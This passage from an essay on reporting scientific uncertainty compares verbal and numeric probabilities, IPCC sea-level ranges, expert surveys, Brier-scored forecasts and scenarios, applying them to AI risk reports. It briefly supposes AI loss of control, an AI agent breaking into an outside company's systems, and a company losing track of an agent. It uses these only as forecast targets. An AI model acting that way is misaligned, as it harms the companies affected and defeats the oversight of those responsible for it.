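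Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has decided that the evidence for it is good enough. Under Jeffrey's division of labour, scientists also still have to judge the borderline slides. But they can give a range, explain which choices affected it and show how different choices would change the result. Readers can then see the value judgments scientists still make, and disagree with them.

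Collins and Mandel's experiments give some support to Jeffrey's approach. They found that words such as "unlikely" convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. The 2026 AI report's phrase for loss of control, "sufficiently likely" to "merit attention", is a recommendation of this kind. It means that the probability exceeds some threshold, but it gives neither the probability nor the threshold. If others are to make policy, as Bengio wants, they need a number for the probability, or at least a range.

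### Remedies for understatement

In its 2021 report, the IPCC began to describe low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes separately from its main projections. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. Unlike the 2013 report, it also gave a figure for a less likely outcome, saying it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because scientists understood the ice sheets so poorly.

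The 2-metre figure has no probability attached, so nobody can use it directly in the decision rule. The designer of a coastal power station can still check whether the station would survive 2 metres and, if a slightly higher site costs little more, choose that site without knowing the probability.

Even when scientists report the worst case, planners may not use it. *Lost in Projection*, a 2026 study of local climate assessments, found that 54% of the assessments acknowledged sea-level rise as deeply uncertain, but only 8.3% of decisions accounted for that uncertainty. Planners based 71% of their decisions on a single projection.

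A second remedy is to report the spread of expert opinion. The 2025 AI report did this in words by describing three groups of experts, and a survey can do it in numbers. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes such as human extinction, but a median alone hides disagreement. If three experts put the chance of losing control of AI at 0.1%, 5% and 70%, the median is 5% but the average is about 25%. A minister who trusts the three equally should use the average in the decision rule and also ask why they disagree so much.

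Surveys also have weaknesses. Worried experts may be more likely to reply, and knowing how to build an AI system doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. A secret ballot of all members of an assessment panel would reduce the first problem, and the panel could publish the results beside its agreed text.

The 2026 AI report tried a third approach by adding scenarios and forecasts. Forecasts have the advantage that people can check them later. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI agent will break into an outside company's systems within a year, and another gives 70%. If it happens, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.09. One result proves little, but if events that a panel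 rates at 20% keep happening 40% of the time, readers can tell that the panel is understating risk without guessing at its motives.

So far the report's forecasts are mostly about what AI will be able to do, rather than the harm it might cause. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but the panel could forecast the smaller events that would come first, such as a break-in of this kind or a company losing track of an agent for more than a day.

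Scenarios are harder to check because they describe what would follow from an assumption without estimating how likely the assumption is. They help governments prepare for several futures at once, but *Lost in Projection* warns that decision-makers tend to read them as predictions, as many people did with RCP8.5. An AI scenario in which progress suddenly accelerates could be misread in the same way unless its authors say roughly how likely they think it is.
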